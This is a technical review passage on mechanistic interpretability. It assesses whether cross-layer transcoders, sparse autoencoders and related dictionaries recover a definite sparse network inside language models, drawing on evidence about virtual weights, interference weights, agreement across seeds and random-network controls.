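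*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* raises doubts about whether dictionaries with cross-layer features capture real cross-layer superposition. In public cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature writes to later layers, the less its encoder resembles any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers. The paper takes this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The evidence is weak, though, because a feature that the model spreads over many neurons in several layers shouldn't resemble any single neuron.

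The other finding concerns crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained on the activations of several layers at once. *fmxcoders* reports that the decoder weights of standard crosscoders spread evenly across layers, but that on average only one or two layers effectively drive each feature's activation. If CLTs behave similarly, a feature that writes to many layers may not be one that the model computes in many layers. This comparison is only suggestive, because crosscoders reconstruct activations and don't replace any computation.

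### Does a skipped step matter?

Skipping a step can be harmless for predicting a model's output on new inputs. In the XOR network, if the inputs can take any value between −1 and 1, the lookup table gives the same final value i as the original for all of them. However, its intermediate values can be wrong. For (1, −1, 0, 0), the original has e = 1, while all features in the lookup table are inactive. The final values differ only for inputs outside this range. For (2, −1, 0, 0), the original gives i = 1 and the lookup table gives 0.

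This lookup table is good enough for predicting answers to ordinary inputs. But two programs can work differently even if they agree on every possible input. For example, one might multiply by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. The lookup table also doesn't satisfy the literal reading of the 2022 hypothesis, because it doesn't respond like the original when somebody changes an intermediate value.

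PLTs are not necessarily more faithful than CLTs. Olah's datapoint feature arose in a single layer, so PLTs can memorize in the same way. In Ameisen and colleagues' interventions on their 18-layer model, PLTs did about as well as CLTs overall. If CLTs often skipped steps that matter and PLTs didn't, the gap would probably be clearer, at least for effects that pass through several layers. But the local replacement models in those tests had frozen normalization, which may have hidden part of the difference.

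### Proposed fixes

Lange and colleagues propose several changes to CLT training but did not test them systematically. They favor a sparsity penalty that sums the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, instead of taking the length of all the vectors joined together. The penalty for N vectors of equal length then grows with N and not √N. Someone who tried this informally on Qwen3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

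The tanh may be the reason. With c = 1, summing the lengths raises the penalty for a feature that writes three vectors of length 1 from tanh(√3) = 0.94 to only tanh(3) = 0.995, compared with 2.28 for three separate features. Summing the lengths can matter only if most features lie in the range where tanh is nearly linear. Applying tanh to each decoder vector before summing would give the full 2.28, but it would also remove the advantage of merging real duplicates.

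Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, for example five. This would prevent the longest jumps and greatly reduce the compute needed for training. In a model with 80 layers, a CLT would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. This limit would not have helped with the XOR network, where the shortcut skips only one layer.

Lange and colleagues consider penalizing large differences in activity between layers, though this could create spurious features in a layer that does little. They also consider rewarding features whose activations follow those of the original model's neurons. This might make it harder to find features that the model stores in superposition, because it ties the replacement to the neurons.

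Olah's Jacobian term could in principle also discourage skipped steps. In the XOR network on the input (1, −1, 1, −1), raising e by 0.1 at the input of layer 2 raises the original's i by 0.1. The CLT has no active features at layer 2, so its estimate doesn't change, and the term would penalize this difference. But Olah tested the term only on a single layer, and for a model in superposition it would also push the CLT to copy the interference.

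## Are the connections between features sparse?

A network can have sparse activity, meaning few of its features are active on any one token, or sparse connections, meaning each feature depends on only a few others. The CLT's training loss penalizes active features but not connections. The hypothesized network also needs sparse connections, because a model like Gemma 2 2B has far too few weights to store a separate connection strength for every pair of features.

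Suppose a layer has 1,000 features, of which 10 are active on each token, and a feature at the next layer is connected to all 1,000. On any one token, at most 10 of these connections have an effect. The feature will look sparsely connected to someone who studies one token at a time, even though describing all its connections takes 1,000 numbers.

### Why the graph for one prompt looks sparse

An attribution graph contains only features that are active on its prompt, and pruning leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. Most of the drop in edges comes from removing nodes, because a graph with a tenth of the nodes has about a hundredth of the pairs of nodes. Removing weak edges between the remaining nodes accounts for only another factor of about five. Ameisen and colleagues say that a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.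 A graph of 300 nodes has fewer than 45,000 pairs, so even a pruned graph can be densely connected. Diagrams in published case studies have only a few boxes because researchers group features by hand and leave out the parts that seem less interesting.

Pruning is also done separately for each prompt. If a feature has 20 strong inputs on each of 1,000 prompts, they could be the same 20 every time or as many as 20,000 different ones. Distinguishing these cases requires a measure of connection that doesn't depend on the prompt.

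### Virtual weights

The natural measure is the virtual weight, the fixed part of the direct connection between two features. For a source feature s that reads the stream at layer j and a target feature t that reads it at a later layer k, it is

V(s→t) = (dₛ(j) + dₛ(j+1) + … + dₛ(k−1)) · eₜ

The sum is everything s writes to the stream before t reads it, and the dot product measures how much of that t picks up. In the three-feature CLT, the virtual weight from A to C is 2. A's activation was 3 on the example prompt, so the edge from A to C was 6. B writes (1, 0) at layer 1 and C reads with (−1, 2), so the virtual weight from B to C is −1. B was inactive on that prompt and had no edge, but it would lower C's score on any prompt where it is active.

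Virtual weights cover only direct connections between features at the same token. A connection through an attention head also has a fixed part, but it is multiplied by an attention weight that changes from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore leave attention out of their virtual weights. This is a serious gap, because much of a feature's effect may be on other tokens.

Because all features read from and write to the same stream, nearly every virtual weight is nonzero, and some are large by chance. In a stream with 2,304 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 0.02 in size. The CLT sketched earlier for Gemma 2 2B has about 1.9 trillion pairs of features. If its directions were random, about 3 million dot products would exceed 0.1 in size, and the largest would be near 0.15.

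Training can make this worse for pairs of features that never occur together, because overlap between them doesn't increase the loss. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network on two sets of 100 features, where each input activated two features from the same set. The virtual weights between the two sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. So a virtual weight between two features may be strong because the features never occur together.

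Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature in their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. When they sorted its connections by the size of the virtual weight, many of the strongest led to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

Ameisen and colleagues also took 1,000 features that are active in addition problems and checked, over about 150 million tokens, which of their connections join features that are ever active together. Most of the smallest weights joined features that were never active together, as did a significant share of even the positive weights larger than 99.9999 percent of the rest. The test is less informative for negative weights, since a strong negative weight may be the reason that the target stays inactive. They regard the result as suggestive, because a larger sample of text might include the missing co-occurrences.

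### Correcting for co-activation

An obvious remedy is to discount connections that rarely act. The expected residual attribution (ERA) of a connection is its virtual weight times the source's activation, averaged over all tokens, with tokens on which the target is inactive counting as zero. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a variant, the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active, because weak activations are often polysemantic:

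TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here E is the average over tokens. Suppose a target feature is always active at the same strength when it is active at all. TWERA is then the virtual weight times the source's average activation on the target's tokens. In a made-up example, four sources give these values:

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Activation on the target's tokens | TWERA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
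| Related topic | 1 | 3 on half of them | 1.5 |
| Active on nearly all text | 0.2 | 10 on all of them | 2.0 |
| Unrelated, never active with the target | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps the target inactive | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The correction removes the unrelated feature, as intended. For the game feature in the 18-layer model, it moved many unrelated connections down the list and kept sensible ones, such as those to a feature for ultimate frisbee and to another feature for saying the name of a game.

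The second row shows a weakness of TWERA, which can rank a source with a small virtual weight first merely because the source is active so often. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values. Because the ranking depends heavily on activation statistics, a readable list is weaker evidence than it seems. Features about games tend to be active together, so a list sorted mostly by co-activation would look sensible even if the virtual weights were random. Shuffling the virtual weights among the pairs would show how much less readable the list becomes, but Ameisen and colleagues report no such comparison.

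The last row shows that TWERA misses inhibition. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known entities suppress features that lead the model to say it can't answer. When the suppression succeeds, the suppressed features are inactive, so TWERA, which is based on co-activation, gives the connection a value near zero even if it is important.

### Where the connections are readable

Ameisen and colleagues got a much clearer picture by studying a small domain. They gave their models all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept only features active on at least 10 of them. This left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model. A plot of the values of a and b that activate a feature completely describes its behavior on these prompts, so nobody has to guess its meaning from examples.

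Most of the virtual weights between these features make sense. Operand features, which respond to one of the two numbers, connect to lookup-table features, which respond to a combination such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The lookup-table features connect to sum features. For example, a feature for sums ending in 5 receives input from the lookup-table features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

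The architecture explains why there is a middle step. Before the threshold, a feature's score is a constant plus one part that depends on a and another that depends on b. The scores for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as the scores for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect a sum of 5 in one step. The same limit applies to the original model's ReLU-like neurons, which makes it plausible that the model has a middle step too.

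For last digits, the connections could be very sparse. Only five pairs of digits, ignoring order, have a sum ending in 5, so a sum feature would need only five inputs if each pair had a single lookup feature. But the evidence from addition shows that the connections are readable, not that there are few of them. Addition is also a favorable case, because many of these features have to work together on the same prompts. A strong unwanted connection would produce wrong answers there, so training would have discouraged it. Lindsey and colleagues also found readable connections in Haiku, where features for specific kinds of harm feed a general feature for harmful requests. But Ameisen and colleagues generally found connections across all contexts difficult to understand.

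### Interference weights

An interference weight is a large virtual weight that does nothing useful. Olah and colleagues define it in two ways, and the pentagon from 2022 illustrates both. The pentagon's virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. If the network had a dimension for each of the five features, each feature would connect only to itself.

One definition compares each virtual weight with the ideal weight, which the larger network would have without compression. The other measures how much the loss changes when a single virtual weight is removed. The table shows the results for directions of length one, a bias of −0.31 and inputs with one or two features active at strength 1.

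| Connection | Virtual weight | Ideal weight | Loss when it is removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 to itself | 1 | 1 | Rises |
| Feature 1 to its neighbor, feature 2 | 0.31 | 0 | Stays the same |
| Feature 1 to feature 3 | −0.81 | 0 | Falls |

The −0.81 weight is harmful because it suppresses feature 3 when features 1 and 3 are active together. The 0.31 weight makes feature 2 appear wrongly when features 1 and 3 are active, but it also offsets the bias when features 1 and 2 are active, and the two effects on the squared error cancel exactly.

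The definitions can give different results. If compression shrinks a useful weight from 1 to 0.8, comparing it with the ideal weight gives an interference of −0.2, while the removal test only shows that the weight is useful.

Olah and colleagues trained a larger version, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from two random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In this model, the real weights are also larger than the interference weights, so a cutoff on size would separate the two fairly well.

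The researchers then replaced the task of returning each feature with one that requires a random, sparse table of connections among 128 features, and compressed it into 16 dimensions. Real and interfering weights now overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them. This resembles what they had seen in a language model, but they found no setting in which the whole pattern survived full training.

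Testing every weight by removing it would work in principle, but 10 million features have about 10¹⁴ pairs. Olah and colleagues therefore compared the removal test with four substitutes that take less computation: weight size, ERA, TWERA and how often the connection acts. The substitutes looked much more promising when judged by the share of the total benefit to the loss they recovered than by how many real weights they found.

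There may also be no clean way to split a weight into real and interfering parts. Suppose a network doubles two features that it stores in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both, so it represents two connections in the larger network. Olah and colleagues conclude that compression may sometimes act more like taking a maximum of the larger network's weights than like adding them. In that case, compressed sensing can't recover the connections, because it assumes addition. They ask readers to treat the whole note as preliminary and to hold its claims with low confidence.

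### Counting useful connections in a language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied the removal test to a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs, including the fixed parts of the attention routes. The resulting 331 million virtual weights reproduce the model exactly once the transcoder's error is added back.

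One of them is a clear case of interference. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN", which ends in the token "IN", with "E". On the direct route from "IN" to the output, the largest virtual weight promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes it worse. Poorly learned features can't explain this, because the weight connects two tokens in the model's vocabulary.

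Turner and colleagues measured how much each weight changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse, and removed the weights with the smallest effects first.

| Virtual weights kept | Number | Multiple of the model's own weights | Rise in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 182 million | 63 | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 34 | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 17 | 0.07 |
| 1% | 3.3 million | 1.1 | Large |

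Most connections are therefore dispensable, but the number that matter is still many times the number of weights in the model. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 percent lowered the loss on average, most of them by very little. About 2.4 percent of the virtual weights would account for 90 percent of the total benefit, and 13.6 percent would account for 99 percent. Even 2.4 percent is 8 million virtual weights, nearly three times the number of weights in the model. The benefit varied continuously, with no gap between effective and ineffective weights.

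Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still dense in these units, and they doubt that a better way of ranking the weights would change this much. This is evidence against sparse connections, at least between the units they chose. A model with 2.9 million weights can't contain 50 million independent connections, so many of the useful ones must repeat a smaller number of patterns. For example, if any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin one, listing the connections between tokens takes a million entries, but adding an intermediate feature for "the word is complete" reduces this to 2,000. Turner and colleagues likewise suggest that the same model might be sparse in units such as languages or parts of speech.

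The study is a limited test of the hypothesis. Its one-layer model has no connections between MLP features, which are the connections that virtual weights in a CLT describe. Some of the transcoder's features are polysemantic, and the model's loss was still falling when training stopped.

The study also shows how to detect inhibition. One transcoder feature is active on line breaks in code. Its largest positive inputs come from token positions, and these roughly cancel out. Strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens make the feature specific to line breaks. Attention brings in similar evidence for all of these tokens, and the negative weights keep the feature inactive on most of the others. Turner and colleagues found these weights by asking what the feature's activation would have been without each one, so their method also detects weights that keep a feature inactive.

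### Training for sparse connections

If ordinary training doesn't encourage sparse connections, one can add a term to the loss that does. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson et al., 2025) trains two SAEs together, one on the input of an MLP and one on its output. Each keeps its 32 most active features per token, which leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of an input and an output feature. The loss includes a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian entries for these pairs.

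On Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty removed most of the large entries. At a moderate strength, it barely affected how well the SAEs preserved the model's predictions, and the features were about as interpretable as before, according to automated ratings. If connections had to be dense, the penalty should have done much more damage.

Farnik and colleagues repeated the training on versions of the same networks with random weights. The Jacobians were substantially sparser for the trained networks, and the penalty also helped more there. So the sparsity seems to reflect something the networks learned, rather than something the SAE method would impose on any network. Ordinary SAEs showed only a small difference between trained and random networks, which suggests that their features line up poorly with the computation. However, the comparison counts entries above fixed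 sizes, so a network whose MLP responds less strongly overall would also look sparser.

A small Jacobian entry shows only that the output feature barely responds to small changes in the input feature, but the entries also predicted the effects of larger changes well. When Farnik and colleagues lowered an input feature's activation by 1 (the median activation is 2.5), the output feature changed by almost exactly the predicted amount for 97.7 percent of pairs.

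More importantly, the penalty applies to one token at a time, and only to features active on that token. The connections still pass through the MLP's neurons, so an output feature could depend on three input features on one token and three different ones on the next. The result therefore supports sparse connections within a single MLP on a single token, which is a weaker claim than the hypothesis.

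Drori (2025), in *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, tried to impose sparse connections over all inputs. The method trains CLTs and attention SAEs together with a mask that switches each virtual weight fully on or off, the same way for every prompt. The features run in two modes. In one, they read the original model's activations. In the other, each feature receives input only from the earlier features it is connected to, plus a direct input from the initial residual stream. A loss term keeps the two modes similar, since the sparse mode could otherwise produce the right activations through different computations.

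On Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, the error fell as Drori allowed more connections per feature. It stayed high even with every connection allowed, because errors accumulated from layer to layer and many features were never active. With about 100 connections per feature, the features and connections Drori inspected were often interpretable. Drori saw little sign that they were more informative than the largest virtual weights of ordinary SAEs, and expects a clear benefit only below about 20 connections per feature. The training problems are too basic for the experiment to be strong evidence for or against the hypothesis.

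Drori also found that the way a dictionary divides up concepts can inflate the number of connections. If it has separate features for animals such as elephants, lizards and cats, a later feature that responds to animals in general needs a connection to each of them, perhaps hundreds in all, where one connection to a general animal feature would do. Replacing the specific features with the general one doesn't solve the problem, because the model may use the general direction in some contexts and the specific directions in others. A dictionary that contains both would count the same part of the activation twice.

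## Do separately trained replacements find the same network?

A dictionary may learn one feature for animals in general or hundreds for particular species, depending partly on its size and partly on chance. If the original model simulates a definite larger network, training runs that differ only in random starting weights, width or architecture should learn roughly the same features and connections. Persistent disagreement would be a serious problem for the hypothesis. Agreement alone would be weak evidence for it, because runs with the same training text and loss also share biases.

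### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the output of the same MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because an SAE's features come in no particular order, they used an algorithm that matched the two SAEs' features one-to-one so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs was as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

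The two SAEs shared only 42 percent of their features. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30 percent. A cosine similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so some shared features may still differ quite a lot. But two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would almost never be that close.

With nine seeds, about 35 percent of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of appearing in each of the other SAEs, only 0.58⁸, or about 1 percent, would be missing from all eight. So some features appear in nearly every run, and a large group seems to appear in only one. The most frequently active features tended to appear in all nine SAEs and the rarest in only one, though many unshared features were active more often than some shared ones.

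This pattern is consistent with a definite network that has a very long list of rare features, if each dictionary learns a different selection of them. In that case, larger dictionaries should overlap more, because they cover more of the list, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlap less. The comparison is imperfect, because the additional features in a larger dictionary represent rarer things and may need more training to settle. Longer training did increase the overlap.

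The unshared features are often interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it scored 0.87 out of 1. Its match in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, responds to characters inside longer words. One run's dictionary can therefore lack interpretable features that another run finds.

SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations agreed more across seeds than SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies had reported more than 90 percent agreement for smaller SAEs with this penalty on GPT-2. Agreement can also come from a shared random seed. Another group had matched features between SAEs for neighboring layers of the Gemma 2 models, but Paulo and Belrose learned from the team that trained these SAEs that all of them had started from the same seed.

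### Seeds and transcoders

SAEs only copy activations, so comparing transcoders is more relevant. Bushnaq and colleagues compared transcoders trained with different seeds on their four-layer language model. For each feature from one seed, they took the highest cosine similarity with any feature from another seed, then averaged these values. They did the same for the pieces of weight matrices that their parameter decomposition produces. Each piece has one vector that reads from the activations and one that writes to them.

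| Method and training target | Average highest similarity between seeds |
| --- | --- |
| PLT, trained to match each MLP's output | 0.81 |
| CLT, trained to match each MLP's output | 0.61 |
| PLT, trained to match the final predictions | 0.44 |
| CLT, trained to match the final predictions | 0.35 |
| Parameter decomposition, reading vectors | 0.52 |
| Parameter decomposition, writing vectors | 0.48 |
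| Parameter decomposition before any training | 0.13 |

Separately trained transcoders agree far better when they have to match every layer than when they only have to match the final predictions. This fits the earlier finding that transcoders trained on the final predictions compensate for one another's errors, since there are many ways to do so. The gap between PLTs and CLTs may have a similar cause, because a CLT could also compute the same thing at different layers. If so, the CLT's ability to write to later layers makes its features less well determined as well as shortening its paths. The numbers come from one small model, and an average of 0.61 could mean that most features match moderately or that some match closely and others hardly at all.

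### What a wider dictionary adds

Changing the width also tests the hypothesis. If a small dictionary contains part of the sparse network, a larger one should contain the same features and some new ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones).

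The first method, stitching, moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a feature lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the new feature has to replace an old one. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". The reconstruction error was still falling at the largest size, so even that SAE was probably incomplete.

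The other features in the larger SAEs resemble features that the smaller ones already had, but they are often narrower, which is called feature splitting. In one example that Leask and colleagues cite, a small SAE has one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as text. A larger SAE has three instead, one for letters in such text, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary characters. Splitting alone would be compatible with the idea of one network, since the three features could be the real ones and the broad feature a blurred version of them.

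Some features in larger SAEs resemble several features in the smaller SAE at once, which is harder to explain this way. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with colored shapes, an example they credit to Lewis Smith. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes, each along its own perpendicular direction of length one. A dictionary with six features represents a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square", each at strength 1. A dictionary with nine features, one for each pair, represents it with a single "blue square" feature at strength √2, whose direction lies halfway between the other two. Both rebuild the activations perfectly. An SAE's sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of activations, is 2λ for the first dictionary and 1.41λ for the second, so training favors the second if the SAE has enough features, even when color and shape are unrelated in the text. With a hundred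 colors and a hundred shapes, a dictionary of pairs would need 10,000 features, while 200 separate color and shape features would be enough.

To see whether real SAE features are combinations like this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of one with 49,152 features. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them for each decoder vector. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features.

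This shows that the Einstein direction is close to a sum of more general directions, but the parts explain only 55 percent of the variance of the decoder vectors. The model could also have a genuine Einstein feature whose direction overlaps with those of related features, because such overlap does little harm. Evidence of how the model uses the direction would settle the question better than its geometry. For example, if a later step responds to anything blue, the dictionary with separate colors needs one connection to that step, while the dictionary of combinations needs one for every shape.

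### Absorption and the "during" test

A related problem is feature absorption. The sparsity penalty can keep a general feature inactive whenever a more specific one is active, which leaves holes in the general feature. For example, a feature for words that start with L may be inactive on "lion" if the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. The holes depend on which specific features a dictionary has, so the same general feature can behave differently in two dictionaries. But Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption explains most of the disagreement between seeds, because other work had found more absorption after longer training, while their SAEs agreed more after longer training.

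CLTs split features too. Ameisen and colleagues often describe features in their graphs as "say X", meaning that the feature makes the model produce a certain word. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be, but each feature was active on only some of them. Features seemed to get narrower as the CLTs grew, though they give no figures for the different sizes.

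Each narrow feature may still represent something, such as one kind of context in which "during" comes next. But if features keep changing as the CLT grows, the 30-million-feature version is not just a more complete copy of what the 300,000-feature version copied. Smaller CLTs have more general features but miss more of the computation. Researchers can get around this by grouping features by hand, but the units in published graphs then depend partly on what they consider one concept.

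Bushnaq and colleagues measured splitting in their four-layer model by comparing transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features. In both PLTs and CLTs, the number of features active at least once per million tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. Of the features in the smaller PLT, 57 percent had more than one counterpart in the larger one, where a counterpart is a decoder vector with a cosine similarity above 0.5. In parameter decomposition, by contrast, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when they increased the number available eightfold, and only 2.7 percent of the parts in the smallest version had more than one counterpart in the largest.

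The method finds a stable number of parts, as one would expect if there were a definite set to find, but parts from different seeds have an average similarity of only about 0.5. PLTs that match each MLP's output have features that agree well across seeds but split as the dictionary grows. No method in this comparison finds both a stable number of parts and similar parts across seeds.

### Features from a network that has learned nothing

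Even if several dictionaries agreed, their shared structure could come from the text rather than from the model's computation. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance in each weight matrix, then trained SAEs on the activations of these randomized networks. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and they scored each description by whether it let a language model tell correctly marked active tokens from incorrectly marked ones.

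In the larger models, random and trained networks had similar scores in many settings, and similar results on the usual measures of reconstruction. The scores fell to about the level of guessing when Heap and colleagues fed the trained model a fresh random vector for every occurrence of a token, so that no word had a consistent representation. This suggests that the scores are high for random networks because language itself is sparse, since any particular word is rare. A random network gives each word its own vector and passes it through the layers without destroying the differences between words. An SAE can then learn a feature for a single word, and the description "active on this word" is correct.

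The result undermines any argument that a model contains a larger sparse network because its features are interpretable. A random network has learned no concepts, yet it yields a wide dictionary with few features active at a time, many of them easy to describe. The result also weakens the evidence from stable features, since nearly all seeds find the most frequent features, and many of these could follow directly from frequent words.

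Heap and colleagues point out that in trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they mostly continue to respond to one or a few. The standard scores don't capture this important difference in abstraction. Two earlier studies found clear gaps between trained and random networks, one with a one-layer transformer and one with models trained on chess games. Heap and colleagues suggest that concepts in chess may not be sparse in the way words are, and the gap they found between trained and random networks was also larger in small models. They also note that a random network performs a simple computation, which an SAE might describe correctly.

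The control covers only SAEs, and some evidence for replacement models doesn't rely on these scores. Changing Texas features to California features made Haiku answer "Sacramento", and no property of the input text alone would produce that answer. Farnik and colleagues did distinguish trained networks from random ones by comparing connections, which suggests that such a control can work if it measures computation.

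Shi and colleagues describe a related control by Korznikov and colleagues, who kept the trained model but held parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts in the model, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. In one version the decoder directions were entirely random, so two such SAEs with different seeds would have no directions in common and could both score well. SAEs can therefore do well on these two tests with directions that training never learned, which may partly explain why different seeds can end up with different features. However, the other parts of these SAEs were still trained, and another group found that SAEs with random decoders did much worse than trained ones on a harder test, which required changing the model's choice of a name with a few features.

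### Must there be one set of features?

Someone who believes in a definite set of features can blame most of these failures on the methods. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the training loss, which has many local optima, so different starting points lead to different solutions. A problem can have one correct answer even if the usual procedure for finding it often gets stuck. In the experiment with artificial data, common kinds of SAE could miss nearly all of the true directions even when there was nothing else to find. The high agreement among layer-by-layer PLTs and on the most frequent features also suggests that part of the set is real.

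Better optimization doesn't necessarily help. In the XOR network, the sparsest CLT matched every layer but left out a step that the original performed. In the example of colored shapes, features for the combinations have a lower loss than separate features for color and shape. In both cases, a perfect optimizer would reach the same wrong solution from every seed. So the defender also has to say what makes a set of features correct, other than having the lowest loss.

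Smith's 2024 post, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questions whether there is a unique, objective way to split a model into features. Paulo and Belrose cite it for the point that the hope of listing all of a model's features depends on there being one. One can accept that some directions stand for concepts without accepting this much stronger assumption.

A defender could reply that the real network has features at several levels, with "animal", "mammal" and "lion" active at once, and that current dictionaries fail because their sparsity penalty makes general and specific features compete. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that they need hierarchical dictionaries, in which features at different levels can coexist. This would preserve the idea of one network, but it would require more active features per token and a rule for which levels to include. Without such a rule,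 one could always add another level between two existing ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues object to any method that explains a model by fitting new functions to its activations. These functions differ in form from the network's own weights and nonlinearities, so it is hard to tell which part of the network a feature corresponds to, or how the network would behave on a different kind of text. The random-network control supports this objection, because activations contain the structure of the data whether or not the model uses it. The problem is smaller for transcoders than for SAEs, since transcoders have to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, but even a perfect match on the training text doesn't guarantee a match on other text.

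Decomposing the weights may not produce a unique answer either. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much agreement between seeds should count, since networks learn well partly because many solutions are equally good. They think many different decompositions may all be faithful to the model. If they are right, disagreement between seeds would not show that any one decomposition is false, but there would be no single network that the model simulates.

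Leask and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, recommend a more practical attitude, treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations and choosing its size to suit the task. Ameisen and colleagues come close to this view when they write that a method's power ultimately lies in producing valid hypotheses about the model's behavior. On this view, a replacement model is a proxy, and two different proxies can both be good, just as a street map and a subway map of the same city can both be accurate.

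This makes the seed results much less troubling, but it gives up the literal reading of the 2022 hypothesis, that the sparse network is there to be found. It also gives up some practical hopes. Paulo and Belrose mention checking a safety property, such as that a model will never lie, by going through all its features, which requires a complete list. Proxies can also contradict each other about the same model. A CLT and a PLT gave opposite accounts of how Gemma completes the MIT license, and two CLTs for Qwen3-0.6B predicted very different effects from what should have been the same intervention. Two proxies can include different things and both be right, but not if they contradict each other.

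The seed studies compare feature directions, which can't show whether two replacements contradict each other or describe the same computation differently. A better test would be to train two CLTs from different seeds, use each to predict how the original model responds to the same changes in its activations, and compare the predictions with each other and with the model's actual response. If both were right despite having different features, they would differ only in how they divide up the same computation.

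## Do other constructions come closer?

A CLT assumes that each unit in the larger network reads one direction, writes one fixed vector to each layer, and belongs to an MLP. If a language model simulates a larger network of another kind, even a perfectly trained CLT would fail to copy it. Researchers have tried several replacements that drop one or more of these assumptions.

### Units that apply a whole linear map

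An active transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, and only the strength depends on the input. A transcoder may therefore need a separate feature for each distinct answer. Suppose a model places the twelve months on a circle, 30 degrees apart, and has to find the month after a given one. A transcoder can do this with twelve features, each of which activates on one month and writes the next. A single 2 × 2 matrix that rotates by 30 degrees works for all twelve months, and the layer has to apply it only when the next month matters.

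In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey and colleagues raise the same concern about addition. They consider features such as "6 + 9" accurate in a sense, but think these features miss structure in the model, because other work suggests that transformers arrange numbers so that simple geometric transformations can do arithmetic. They expect that a transcoder large enough to capture everything would need an astronomical number of features. Their alternative replaces an MLP with

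f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) × UₜVₜx

Each unit t has a switch and a map. The switch works like a transcoder's encoder. It measures how far x points along eₜ, subtracts bₜ and applies a nonlinear function φ. The map multiplies x by the matrix UₜVₜ, which has a limited rank, between 32 and 512, to keep the number of weights manageable.

On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, these mixtures had a much lower reconstruction error than transcoders with the same number of weights and active units. The smallest mixtures beat transcoders that took 1,024 times as much compute to train and had about 10 million features. On Anthropic's 18-layer model, the mixtures also matched the original layer's Jacobian substantially better than the transcoders did.

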